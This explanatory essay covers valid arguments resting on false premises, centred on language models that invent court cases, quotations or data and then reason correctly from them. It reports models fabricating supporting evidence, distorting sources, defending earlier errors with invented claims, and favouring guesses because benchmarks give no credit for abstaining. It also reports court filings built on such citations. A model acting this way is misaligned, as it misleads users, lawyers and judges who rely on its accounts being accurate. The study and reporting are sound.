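# Valid-seeming arguments built on false premises and how evaluators miss them

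## Valid arguments, false premises and two kinds of checking

An argument can fail because its premises are false or because its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Logicians have distinguished these two faults since Aristotle. The distinction matters for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, because they sometimes invent a court case, theorem, study or statistic and then reason from it correctly. Someone who checks only the reasoning will find no error, even though the conclusion is unsupported.

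Suppose a passenger injures a knee on a flight and later sues the airline. The passenger's lawyer argues:

1. In *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a federal appeals court held that a passenger has 24 months to sue an airline, not counting any time when a bankruptcy stay (a freeze on claims against a bankrupt company) protects the airline.
2. The court hearing this suit must follow that decision.
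3. The passenger sued 29 months after the injury, and a bankruptcy stay protected the airline for eight of those months.
4. So only 21 months count, and the passenger sued in time.

Statements 1 to 3 are premises, which the argument relies on but does not derive. ChatGPT made up the *Varghese* case for a lawyer who needed a rule of this sort. Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyer and a colleague in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

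The argument is still valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. If an appeals court had decided *Varghese* that way, and the other two premises were true, the passenger would have sued in time. No court did, so the argument is unsound.

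Many legal arguments are syllogisms. The University of Texas School of Law (2006) advises students to frame a legal issue this way, with a rule of law as the major premise and the key facts of the problem as the minor premise. An invented precedent can replace the rule without changing the rest of the argument's structure.

### True conclusions from false premises

The argument "All fish are mammals; whales are fish; therefore whales are mammals" is valid and has a true conclusion, but both its premises are false. Aristotle gave the same kind of example in *Prior Analytics*: every stone is an animal, every man is a stone, so every man is an animal. He wrote that such a conclusion is true "only in respect to the fact, not to the reason".

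Aristotle also proved that a valid argument with true premises can never have a false conclusion. A reader who recognizes that a valid argument's conclusion is false therefore knows to look for a false premise. A true conclusion does not show whether the premises are true, so a teacher who knows that whales are mammals and marks only the conclusion will give the fish argument full marks.

A false premise also doesn't refute the conclusion. The passenger may have sued in time under another rule that the lawyer never mentioned. But the discovery about *Varghese* removes the reason given for believing that the passenger did.

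### Four kinds of false premise

The airline argument could rest on a false premise in several ways, and each requires a different search. The *Zicherman* decision in this table is real, and Castel describes it in his order.

| Kind of false premise | In the airline case | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation: the source does not exist | The lawyer cites *Varghese* | A search for the case finds nothing |
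| Misgrounded citation: the source exists but does not say what the lawyer cites it for | The lawyer cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* (1996) for the rule on bankruptcy stays; that decision concerns damages after a relative's death and does not discuss such stays | Someone reads the decision |
| Invented fact or datum | No bankruptcy stay ever protected the airline | The bankruptcy court's records |
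| False statement offered without a source | "Passengers have three years to sue an airline" | The checker has to work out where to look, here the treaty that sets a two-year limit |

The term "misgrounded" comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues (2024). Their example is the true claim that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer making this claim is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision that does not support the claim, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. A misgrounded answer can therefore make a true statement but be wrong that the source supports it, and anyone who relies on the source's authority relies on that error too. Magesh and colleagues count the *Miranda* answer as a hallucination but the answer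 with no citation only as incomplete, since it asserts nothing false.

Courts have had to make similar distinctions. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions on AI errors, which held 1,522 cases by the end of May 2026. He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented sources, and his entries for fabricated material include invented exhibits as well as invented cases. A false quote from a real decision counts as a misgrounded citation here, because the source exists but does not contain the quoted words.

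An invented premise is a false premise that the model produced itself. Models also pick up false premises from users' questions, and one answer can contain both kinds. Magesh and colleagues asked the research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool repeated the question's false premise that the judge existed and added a false claim that he wrote the opinion in a real case, with a citation that anyone could look up.

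### Essential and incidental premises

Sometimes a conclusion doesn't depend on a false premise in the argument. Suppose the lawyer adds that the passenger has never sued anyone before, and this is false. The conclusion still follows from the other statements, but it wouldn't follow without the holding in *Varghese*.

In an intermediate case, the lawyer cites two precedents, each enough to establish the rule, so the argument survives the loss of either one but not of both. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give a larger example of such redundancy. A telephone survey asks 1,000 people about their party, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on every report, but "at least 600 are Democrats" is safer because it would still follow if any 29 of the 629 reports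 dropped out.

### How doubt adds up

Premises are seldom certain, and the philosopher Ernest Adams studied how much of the doubt about them passes to the conclusion. Call the improbability of a statement 1 minus its probability. Adams's result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits first to Suppes in 1966, is that in a valid argument the improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises. With U for improbability, C for the conclusion and P₁ to Pₙ for the premises:

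U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is never greater than the sum of each premise's chance of being false, so the conclusion's chance of being false can't exceed that sum either.

If a valid argument has ten premises, each 95% probable, then each premise has an improbability of 0.05. These add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 50%. With twenty such premises the guarantee falls to zero, even though each premise on its own looks like something a careful person would accept.

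The 50% is a worst case. It requires that no two premises are ever false together, so that each is false in a separate 5% of cases, and that the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of another, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 95%. Logic alone can't determine which of these applies, so Adams and Levine don't assume independence, which they regard as a further, inductive assumption about the world. Independence is doubtful for premises that one model wrote all at once, since a gap in what the model learned could make several of them false together. All these figures are minimums for the conclusion, which may be true even when a premise is false, as with the whales.

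The worst case occurs in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one certain winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% probable, and so is the same statement about every other ticket. The improbabilities of these 1,000 statements add up to exactly 1, and together the statements validly imply that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.

The bound has two consequences for arguments with invented premises. Once an evaluator (any person or program that judges an argument) learns that an essential premise is false, that premise's improbability is 1, and the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero, however solid the other nine are. Checking the reasoning more carefully also cannot raise the guarantee for the ten-premise argument above 50%, because the bound already assumes that the argument is valid.

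Adams also proved a finer version, which weights each premise by how essential it is. An essential premise has a weight of 1 and an irrelevant one 0. Where either of two premises would do, each has a weight of 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that uses letters for the premises, and it can be applied to a legal brief. Suppose the facts of the case have an improbability of 1/11, each of two interchangeable precedents 2/11, and an irrelevant remark 4/11. The plain sum is 9/11, which guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 2/11. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 + 0, or 3/11, which raises the guaranteed probability to 8/11.

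The facts and a single precedent would give the same 3/11. The second precedent adds nothing to the guarantee, because both precedents might be false in exactly the same circumstances. It helps only if there is some reason to think they would not be false together, and there may well be no such reason when both citations come from the same model.

### Checking inferences and checking premises

An inference check tests whether a step follows from what came before. It needs only the text, because validity depends on form. If A stands for fish, B for mammals and C for whales, the whale argument becomes "all A are B, all C are A, so all C are B." A reader can confirm that this is valid without knowing anything about whales. Checking the airline argument takes a little arithmetic (29 minus 8 is 21, which is less than 24) but no knowledge of aviation law.

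Checking an inference in ordinary prose is harder than it sounds because people leave premises out. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" is valid only with the added premise that bachelors are unmarried. A checker often finds a missing premise like this and then has to ask whether it is true.

That question calls for a premise check, which tests whether a premise is true or whether its source says so. The text alone can't settle either. Magesh and colleagues say that checking a citation in a legal research tool means clicking through to the source, reading and understanding it, assessing its authority, and comparing it with the claim. They consider misgrounded citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases because misgrounded citations are subtler and harder to spot. In one of their examples, a tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had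 overturned, but the answer depended on how *Reynolds* described an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which was no longer good law. A reader who looked up *Reynolds* would have found a genuine decision with a favorable symbol beside it in the database, and would have missed the fault without knowing what had happened to *Casey*.

For *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label the reasoning steps in language models' answers. The researchers separated the checks of logic and fact because the two ways of thinking can interfere with each other. When labeling logic, annotators assumed that every outside fact was correct. Suppose an answer puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The annotators were to mark that inference correct, although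 the Texas figure is wrong. When checking facts, they compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia passages, a limit the researchers set partly to save money.

In the main set of 1,002 answers, 1,063 of the 1,250 logical steps were correct. The annotators found full support in only 864 of 3,502 pairings of a factual step with a passage, so fewer than half of the 1,979 factual steps were fully supported. The rest are not necessarily false, because three passages can easily miss a fact and about a quarter of the questions were estimation puzzles designed to be hard to look up. The models, which included GPT-3, are also long out of date. Even so, the results show that a premise check often ends without a verdict, even when the checker is given the evidence.

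The inference check was not easy either. Agreement between annotators was 0.46 on logic and 0.49 on support from sources, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Checking an inference requires only the text, while checking a premise takes a library, time and sometimes a specialist.

An argument can pass both checks and still mislead. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. The premise is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and the conclusion, which follows validly, is that tariffs will go up 10% for France or for some other European countries. Readers of the conclusion tend to infer that other countries may face the rise, which the premise does not support.

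### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Developers who train a model to reason also have to decide what to check. They can give feedback on the final answer only, which is called outcome supervision, or on each step, which is called process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a shift since then from judging answers alone toward judging the steps as well. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that outcome supervision gives credit to solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning.

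Human graders are expensive, so developers often use models instead. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or reviews text, usually following written instructions. A process reward model is trained to score the individual steps of another model's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' version estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

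## How language models come to reason correctly from invented premises

ChatGPT invented the holding in *Varghese* to fit the passenger's argument. Language models produce premises like this partly because their training and testing favor guessing over admitting ignorance. They also accept false assumptions in users' questions, build on their own earlier mistakes, and make up a missing step when an argument needs one.

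### Guesses in place of "I don't know"

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this stage leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of telling whether a given statement is true.

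Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Let V be the number of possible true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The model can take this test if we count it as answering "true" whenever it would produce the statement with a probability above 1/E. It can then make two kinds of mistake:

- It answers "true" to a fraction f of the false statements. There are f × E of these, and it would produce each with a probability above 1/E, so it produces false statements of this kind at a rate of at least f.
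- It answers "false" to true statements that make up a share q of the training text. A well-calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does, which is q. The true ones can take up at most V/E of this, so the rest goes to false statements.

The model's error rate on the test is the average of f and q. If δ stands for its miscalibration at the threshold, then:

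rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. So a pretrained model that can't recognize true birthdays will state false ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave January 1, June 15 and July 3, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

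For arbitrary facts like these, the paper also shows that the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data. If that share is 20% and there are a billion examples, the correction terms for birthdays lower the bound to about 19%, leaving δ aside. The names, dates and page numbers of obscure court decisions are probably much like birthdays in this respect.

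Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) describes a limitation of that version, which defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's errors count as facts. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones but assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates in practice.

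Reasoning can correct some of a model's errors, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthday. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one.

Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and further training could teach a language model to abstain too. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A training reward that counts only correct answers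 creates the same incentive.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with an even chance of being right has an expected score of −4, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

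### False assumptions in the question

Users often supply a false premise themselves. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and asked models about each at five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that antibiotics cure flu, the levels would look like this:

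| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks neutrally | "Do antibiotics cure flu?" |
| 1 | Expresses a tentative belief | "I think antibiotics can cure flu. Is that right?" |
| 2 | Takes the claim for granted and refers to evidence | "Which studies show that antibiotics cure flu?" |
| 3 | Requests an article supporting the claim | "Write an article on how antibiotics cure flu." |
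| 4 | Demands one with citations | "Write a report proving that antibiotics cure flu, and cite the research." |

The study covered six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their performance with reasoning on against their performance with it off or set to a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The models became more likely to agree with a claim as the presupposition grew stronger, whether or not the claim was true. Even with reasoning, they left 37% to 70% of the false claims unchallenged at level 4.

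Reasoning sometimes made a model more skeptical of true and false claims alike. In Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, it raised accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered accuracy on true ones from 77% to 70%. Across the models, it also led to fewer neutral answers, so the remaining mistakes were more often definite judgments.

The researchers then read 240 responses in which two of the models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those cases, it made small errors while gathering evidence, then built on them to reach a coherent, confident and false conclusion. In 43% of the 240 responses, the model selected favorable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost all of it at levels 3 and 4.

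A user who demands a report proving a claim is asking for advocacy, so some level 4 responses may reflect obedience more than a mistaken belief. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models often assume the user wants agreement. The report has the same effect on later readers in either case.

Plain questions can also mislead a model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put 110 questions with false premises, such as ones about things that don't exist, to Apple's small on-device model for app developers. It answered 69% of them confidently. Three models of similar size did so for 26%, 13% and 7%, although they ran on different software, which may account for part of the gap. Apple's model refused fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions, so the problem was a failure to recognize which questions had no answer, not simply a learned habit of answering everything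 or nothing.

Its mistakes were also hard to see. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could observe, such as length, hedging and readability, in 3,019 of its confident answers. A classifier using these features to separate right answers from wrong ones scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Models that check premises only when told

Some models can find faulty premises but rarely check for them. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on programming problems damaged by inserting misleading comments or hints or by deleting necessary information. Each model received each damaged problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

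| Model | Faulty premises reported without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% |

The instruction helped every model. O4-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate without it, so a model that reasons at length doesn't necessarily question its premises. The percentages cover only damaged problems, so they don't measure how often the instruction led models to find fault with undamaged ones. Checking also took more text. GPT-4.1's answers with the instruction were nearly twice as long as its answers to the undamaged problems.

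Newer models also miss many faulty premises when nobody tells them to look. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave 11 models 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, along with information about the user and the available items. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the information doesn't include type size. The models noticed the flaw in 51.5% of requests on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 60.0%, and GPT-5.5 reached 59.6%. The better models had difficulty mostly with noticing that something was wrong, and usually identified the cause correctly once they did.

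### Early errors that later steps defend

A model writes its answer in order, and each part depends on what it has already written. Suppose it writes that 7,919 is not prime, when in fact it is. To support that answer, it then writes that 7,919 = 17 × 467. The conclusion follows validly from this premise, but the premise is false because 17 × 467 is 7,939.

Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues named this pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). The chatbots they studied often gave a wrong answer, then justified it with a false statement. When the researchers asked about that statement separately, the chatbots often identified it as false. This suggests that the models generated the statement to fit the answer they had already given, and that missing knowledge was not the only cause.

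Current reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which should reduce the pressure to defend a hasty "yes" or "no". But a model can also end up defending an early error in its reasoning, as happened in many of the responses that Sathyanathan and colleagues read. The researchers suggest that models recover more easily from errors in mathematics and logic than from errors of fact. A model can check a multiplication by redoing it from the text, but an invented study may not contradict anything else in the text, so later steps give the model no reason to go back.

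Snowballing explains how one false statement leads to more, but not where the first one comes from. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming hallucination on word-by-word writing, since people also speak one word at a time. Their lower bound on the hallucination rate applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, however it generates text.

### Writing the missing link

Sometimes a model has a conclusion to reach and some true premises, but nothing that connects them. In the imagined suit against the airline, the passenger sued in time only if the bankruptcy stay paused the limitations period, so the argument needs a rule to that effect. Legal writing usually supports such a rule with a case name, a court, a year and a holding. A plausible continuation therefore includes all of these, whether or not the model knows of a suitable case.

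An invented holding can fit a legal argument exactly, so the next step is likely to be valid, whereas a real precedent has its own facts and exceptions and may fit badly. In a proof, the invented premise may be a lemma, as with the invented theorem in First Proof, a 2026 test of AI on research mathematics. In a scientific argument it may be a measurement, and in the request for a book with large type it is the type size.

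The fabricated evidence that Sathyanathan and colleagues found fits this explanation, since it appeared almost only when users asked for writing in support of a claim. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately told DeepSeek-R1 to forge facts that would support false claims, in order to build LoFa, a collection of misleading arguments for testing other models.

One claim was that oxygen is not the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. The forged support cites a "Granite Analysis Project" by an "International Geochemical Society", which supposedly found that silicon makes up 55.4% of the crust's mass and oxygen 27.3%. If silicon made up more than half the mass, oxygen could not be the most abundant element by mass, so the conclusion follows from the first figure alone. Oxygen actually makes up about 46% of the crust's mass, well ahead of silicon.

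Another argument in the collection credits a "Dr. Helena Richter" with finding that silicon makes up 62% of the crust. The two invented figures contradict each other, but someone who reads only one of the arguments won't notice. Shen and colleagues asked for these fabrications, so LoFa shows how readily a model can invent supporting facts on request, but doesn't measure how often it does so unasked.

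Invented authorities also misled other models. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions it had already answered correctly, then presented up to three misleading arguments for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided the wrong answer 71% of the time on average across ten kinds of fallacy, but only 39% of the time against appeals to authority, many of which used invented experts and findings. Prompting it to reason step by step improved its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by about two points. Step-by-step reasoning can expose a bad inference, but it cannot establish whether a cited expert exists.

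### What web search changes

A model with web search can look for a real source instead of inventing one. It still has to find a relevant source, read it correctly and report its contents accurately. Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that legal research tools with access to real decisions still cited some decisions for claims that weren't in them.

Chen and colleagues' tests offer more recent, indirect evidence. They graded whether each response stayed faithful to the information in the prompt, and separated distortions of that information from severe fabrications:

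| Model | Responses that distorted the evidence | Responses with severe fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 25.8% | 46.2% |

The older Llama model fabricated more often than it distorted, while all the newer models distorted more often than they fabricated. Fabrication was much rarer in the newer models, but distortion was about as common in some of them as in Llama. If the same holds for web search, searching will replace many fabricated citations with misgrounded ones, which are harder to spot. The comparison is imperfect because these models received their evidence in the prompt instead of searching for it.

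Search can also return a source that is false. A model may then report the source accurately and still reason from a false premise, and checking the citation against the source will not reveal the error. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly rejected 95% of the hardest group of false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence. When it saw fabricated evidence, the rate fell to 39% in the first round and 25% in the fifth.

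Search doesn't change the incentive to guess either. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still favors an invented answer.

### Figures for models released in 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on factual hallucinations and false premises. The distinction is useful because a model that can state the facts about a subject correctly may still answer a question as if its false premise were true.

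OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and leaves out even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't judge how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance.

Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model better at admitting ignorance. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in independent tests by the company Artificial Analysis. The model came first for factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models refuse or admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

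## Court filings that rest on cases that do not exist

A court filing normally has several readers with some reason to doubt it. In a US federal court, the lawyer who signs it certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments, and co-counsel often sign too. The other side answers it, a judge rules on it, and an appeals court may review the ruling. Any of them can check that a cited case exists by searching for its name in a legal database. Fabricated citations have still got past all of them, often because each person assumed that someone else had checked.

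### A brief that almost became an order

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the plaintiff accused her insurer of handling a claim in bad faith. State Farm withheld notes by its claims staff, saying that attorney-client privilege covered them. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to manage such disputes. Lacey's lawyers wanted him to read the notes himself, and in April 2025 they sent him a ten-page brief.

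Part of the brief argued, roughly, that claims notes are privileged only if a lawyer wrote or requested them and they were meant for use in legal advice. It said State Farm's adjusters wrote these notes in the ordinary course of business and addressed none of them to a lawyer, so the notes were not privileged. The reasoning is valid, but the brief took its rule from a supposed quotation from *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real 1985 decision that does not contain those words. The brief also cited *Booth v. Allstate*, a nonexistent case in which a court had supposedly held that insurers can't use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith.

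Wilner wrote that the authorities left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)", so he looked them up. He couldn't find the *National Steel* quotation in the decision, and he couldn't find *Booth* by its citation or its name. He emailed the lawyers about both, and two hours later they sent a corrected brief that removed those two errors but contained about half a dozen others. In a message, an associate called the two references inadvertent and did not mention AI. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

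About nine of the original brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers' sworn statements went through the errors one by one. These were the worst:

| Citation in the brief | Fault | What the lawyers later said about the legal point |
|---|---|---|
| *Booth v. Allstate* | No such case | Correct, and other courts have held it |
| *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* | No such case | Nothing; they withdrew the citation |
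| *National Steel Products v. Superior Court* | Real case, invented quotation | They substituted a more general statement |
| *Aetna v. Superior Court* | Real case, invented quotation | Generally correct |
| *Lipton v. Superior Court* | Real case, invented quotation | Correct, according to one of them |

The invented *National Steel* quotation was replaced with a real sentence from the decision, to the effect that courts construe privilege strictly because it suppresses relevant facts. But that principle doesn't settle whether a note has to come from a lawyer to be privileged, so the conclusion no longer follows.

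The errors began when a senior lawyer, busy preparing for another trial, used AI tools to write an outline. He sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them how he had made it, and they based the brief on it. A K&L Gates partner later said that he never doubted the citations, because he respected the lawyer who sent them, and that he presumed the final stages would include a proper citation check. The senior lawyer assumed that somebody had done one, but nobody had. State Farm's lawyers had no chance to catch the errors, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time.

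In May 2025 Wilner struck the briefs, refused to order any further disclosure and made the two firms pay $31,100. He wrote that he had almost put the invented material into a judicial order, which he found scarier than the brief itself.

### What the drafters' tools get wrong

Lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer in *Lacey* used a chatbot, Google's Gemini, but also two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool. He couldn't say whether a tool had produced the errors or he had introduced them while copying out his notes.

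Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. They counted citations to sources that didn't support the claim as hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43%. Although Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similarly low hallucination rates, they weren't equally useful. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

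These figures are out of date because the companies have since replaced the models behind their products. Misgrounded citations are still the harder kind to catch, because a lawyer may see no need to read the decision when a tool links every claim to a real case.

### Two fake cases in a dispute over a dog

The special master in *Lacey* caught the problem before he ruled, but the California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Joan Pablo Torres Campos* (2026) describes two fake cases that nobody caught until after the ruling. Torres had asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra, a dog his former partner Munoz had kept. Munoz's lawyer, who was also her cousin, replied that *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden* required courts to consider the emotional well-being and stability of the people involved.

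No *Twigg* case exists, and the citation given for it leads to a criminal case. A real *Teegarden* case exists, but it has a different date and citation and concerns spousal support for a husband with lupus. Munoz then cited *Twigg* in her own sworn declaration. Torres replied to the declaration without pointing out that the case was fictitious.

The court commissioner ruled against Torres after a hearing and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited both of the nonexistent cases Munoz's side had cited as the basis for weighing the parties' well-being and stability, and the commissioner signed it. Nobody recorded the hearing, and Munoz's lawyer said she couldn't remember whether anyone had argued the two cases there.

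The appeals court also missed the fake cases at first. It had dismissed Torres's appeal because he filed no opening brief, and he asked it to reinstate the appeal. Munoz's lawyer opposed the request, citing *Twigg* and *Teegarden* to argue that the appeal raised nothing new. The court denied the request, though the judges did not say they had relied on the fake cases. Torres told them in a second request that the cases were invented.

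Munoz's lawyer called that accusation baseless. She gave a decision date for *Twigg* and two further citations, all fictitious, and accused the other side of failing to do basic research. She admitted that *Twigg* did not exist only when the court ordered her to produce a copy. The court fined her $5,000.

It isn't certain that a language model invented *Twigg*. Munoz had found it in a Reddit article by a blogger who writes about divorce and pets. The lawyer conceded that some of her other false details might have come from AI tools, and the court thought that AI had apparently generated the false *Teegarden*. But she said she had trusted *Twigg* because she assumed that citations in the trial court's official record had already been vetted, and that explanation would apply to an invented case from any source. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney in a different district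 of the California Court of Appeal, uses the title phrase for this process, in which a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

### Orders that lawyers write for judges

Busy trial judges in many American states ask a lawyer to draft the order they will sign. This lets a false premise pass from a party's brief into a ruling without anyone checking it.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case from 2025, a wife asked the trial court to reopen the judgment because she had not received proper notice of the suit. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both earlier, and the order named that lawyer as its preparer, but the appeals court made no finding about who had put them in. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* described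 the case as the first in which the blog's author had seen a court note such a citation in a judge's order.

The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer didn't address this, and 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's own appeal brief were bogus. One was an invented Georgia Supreme Court decision awarding attorney's fees for an appeal. Georgia's courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute the lawyer cited doesn't allow such fees. The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could.

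Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing down and shooting a driver, Kenneth Herring, after a hit-and-run. A prosecutor used AI to draft the briefs opposing her request for a new trial and then the order denying it, which the trial judge signed in September 2025. At oral argument in March 2026, the chief justice of Georgia's Supreme Court told the prosecutor that at least five cited cases didn't exist and at least five more didn't support the points they were cited for, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026).

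The prosecutor first said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she acknowledged using AI and not checking its output. Writing for the court in *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The court suspended the prosecutor from practicing before it for six months. It did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial.

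The justices first asked about nine bad citations in the order but missed at least two others, even though they were already checking it for such errors. The prosecutor then found twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs. One of these, *Bryant v. State*, was also in the order and appears not to exist. The court found another in the order, *Hamm v. State*, which doesn't support the point it was cited for. Wilner had likewise caught only two of about nine bad citations on his first reading.

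Five weeks after *Payne*, Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another order that a plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The order misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated case. In *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, Berman quotes the judges calling it "regrettable" that the trial court had caught none of these errors.

### Fake cases from both sides

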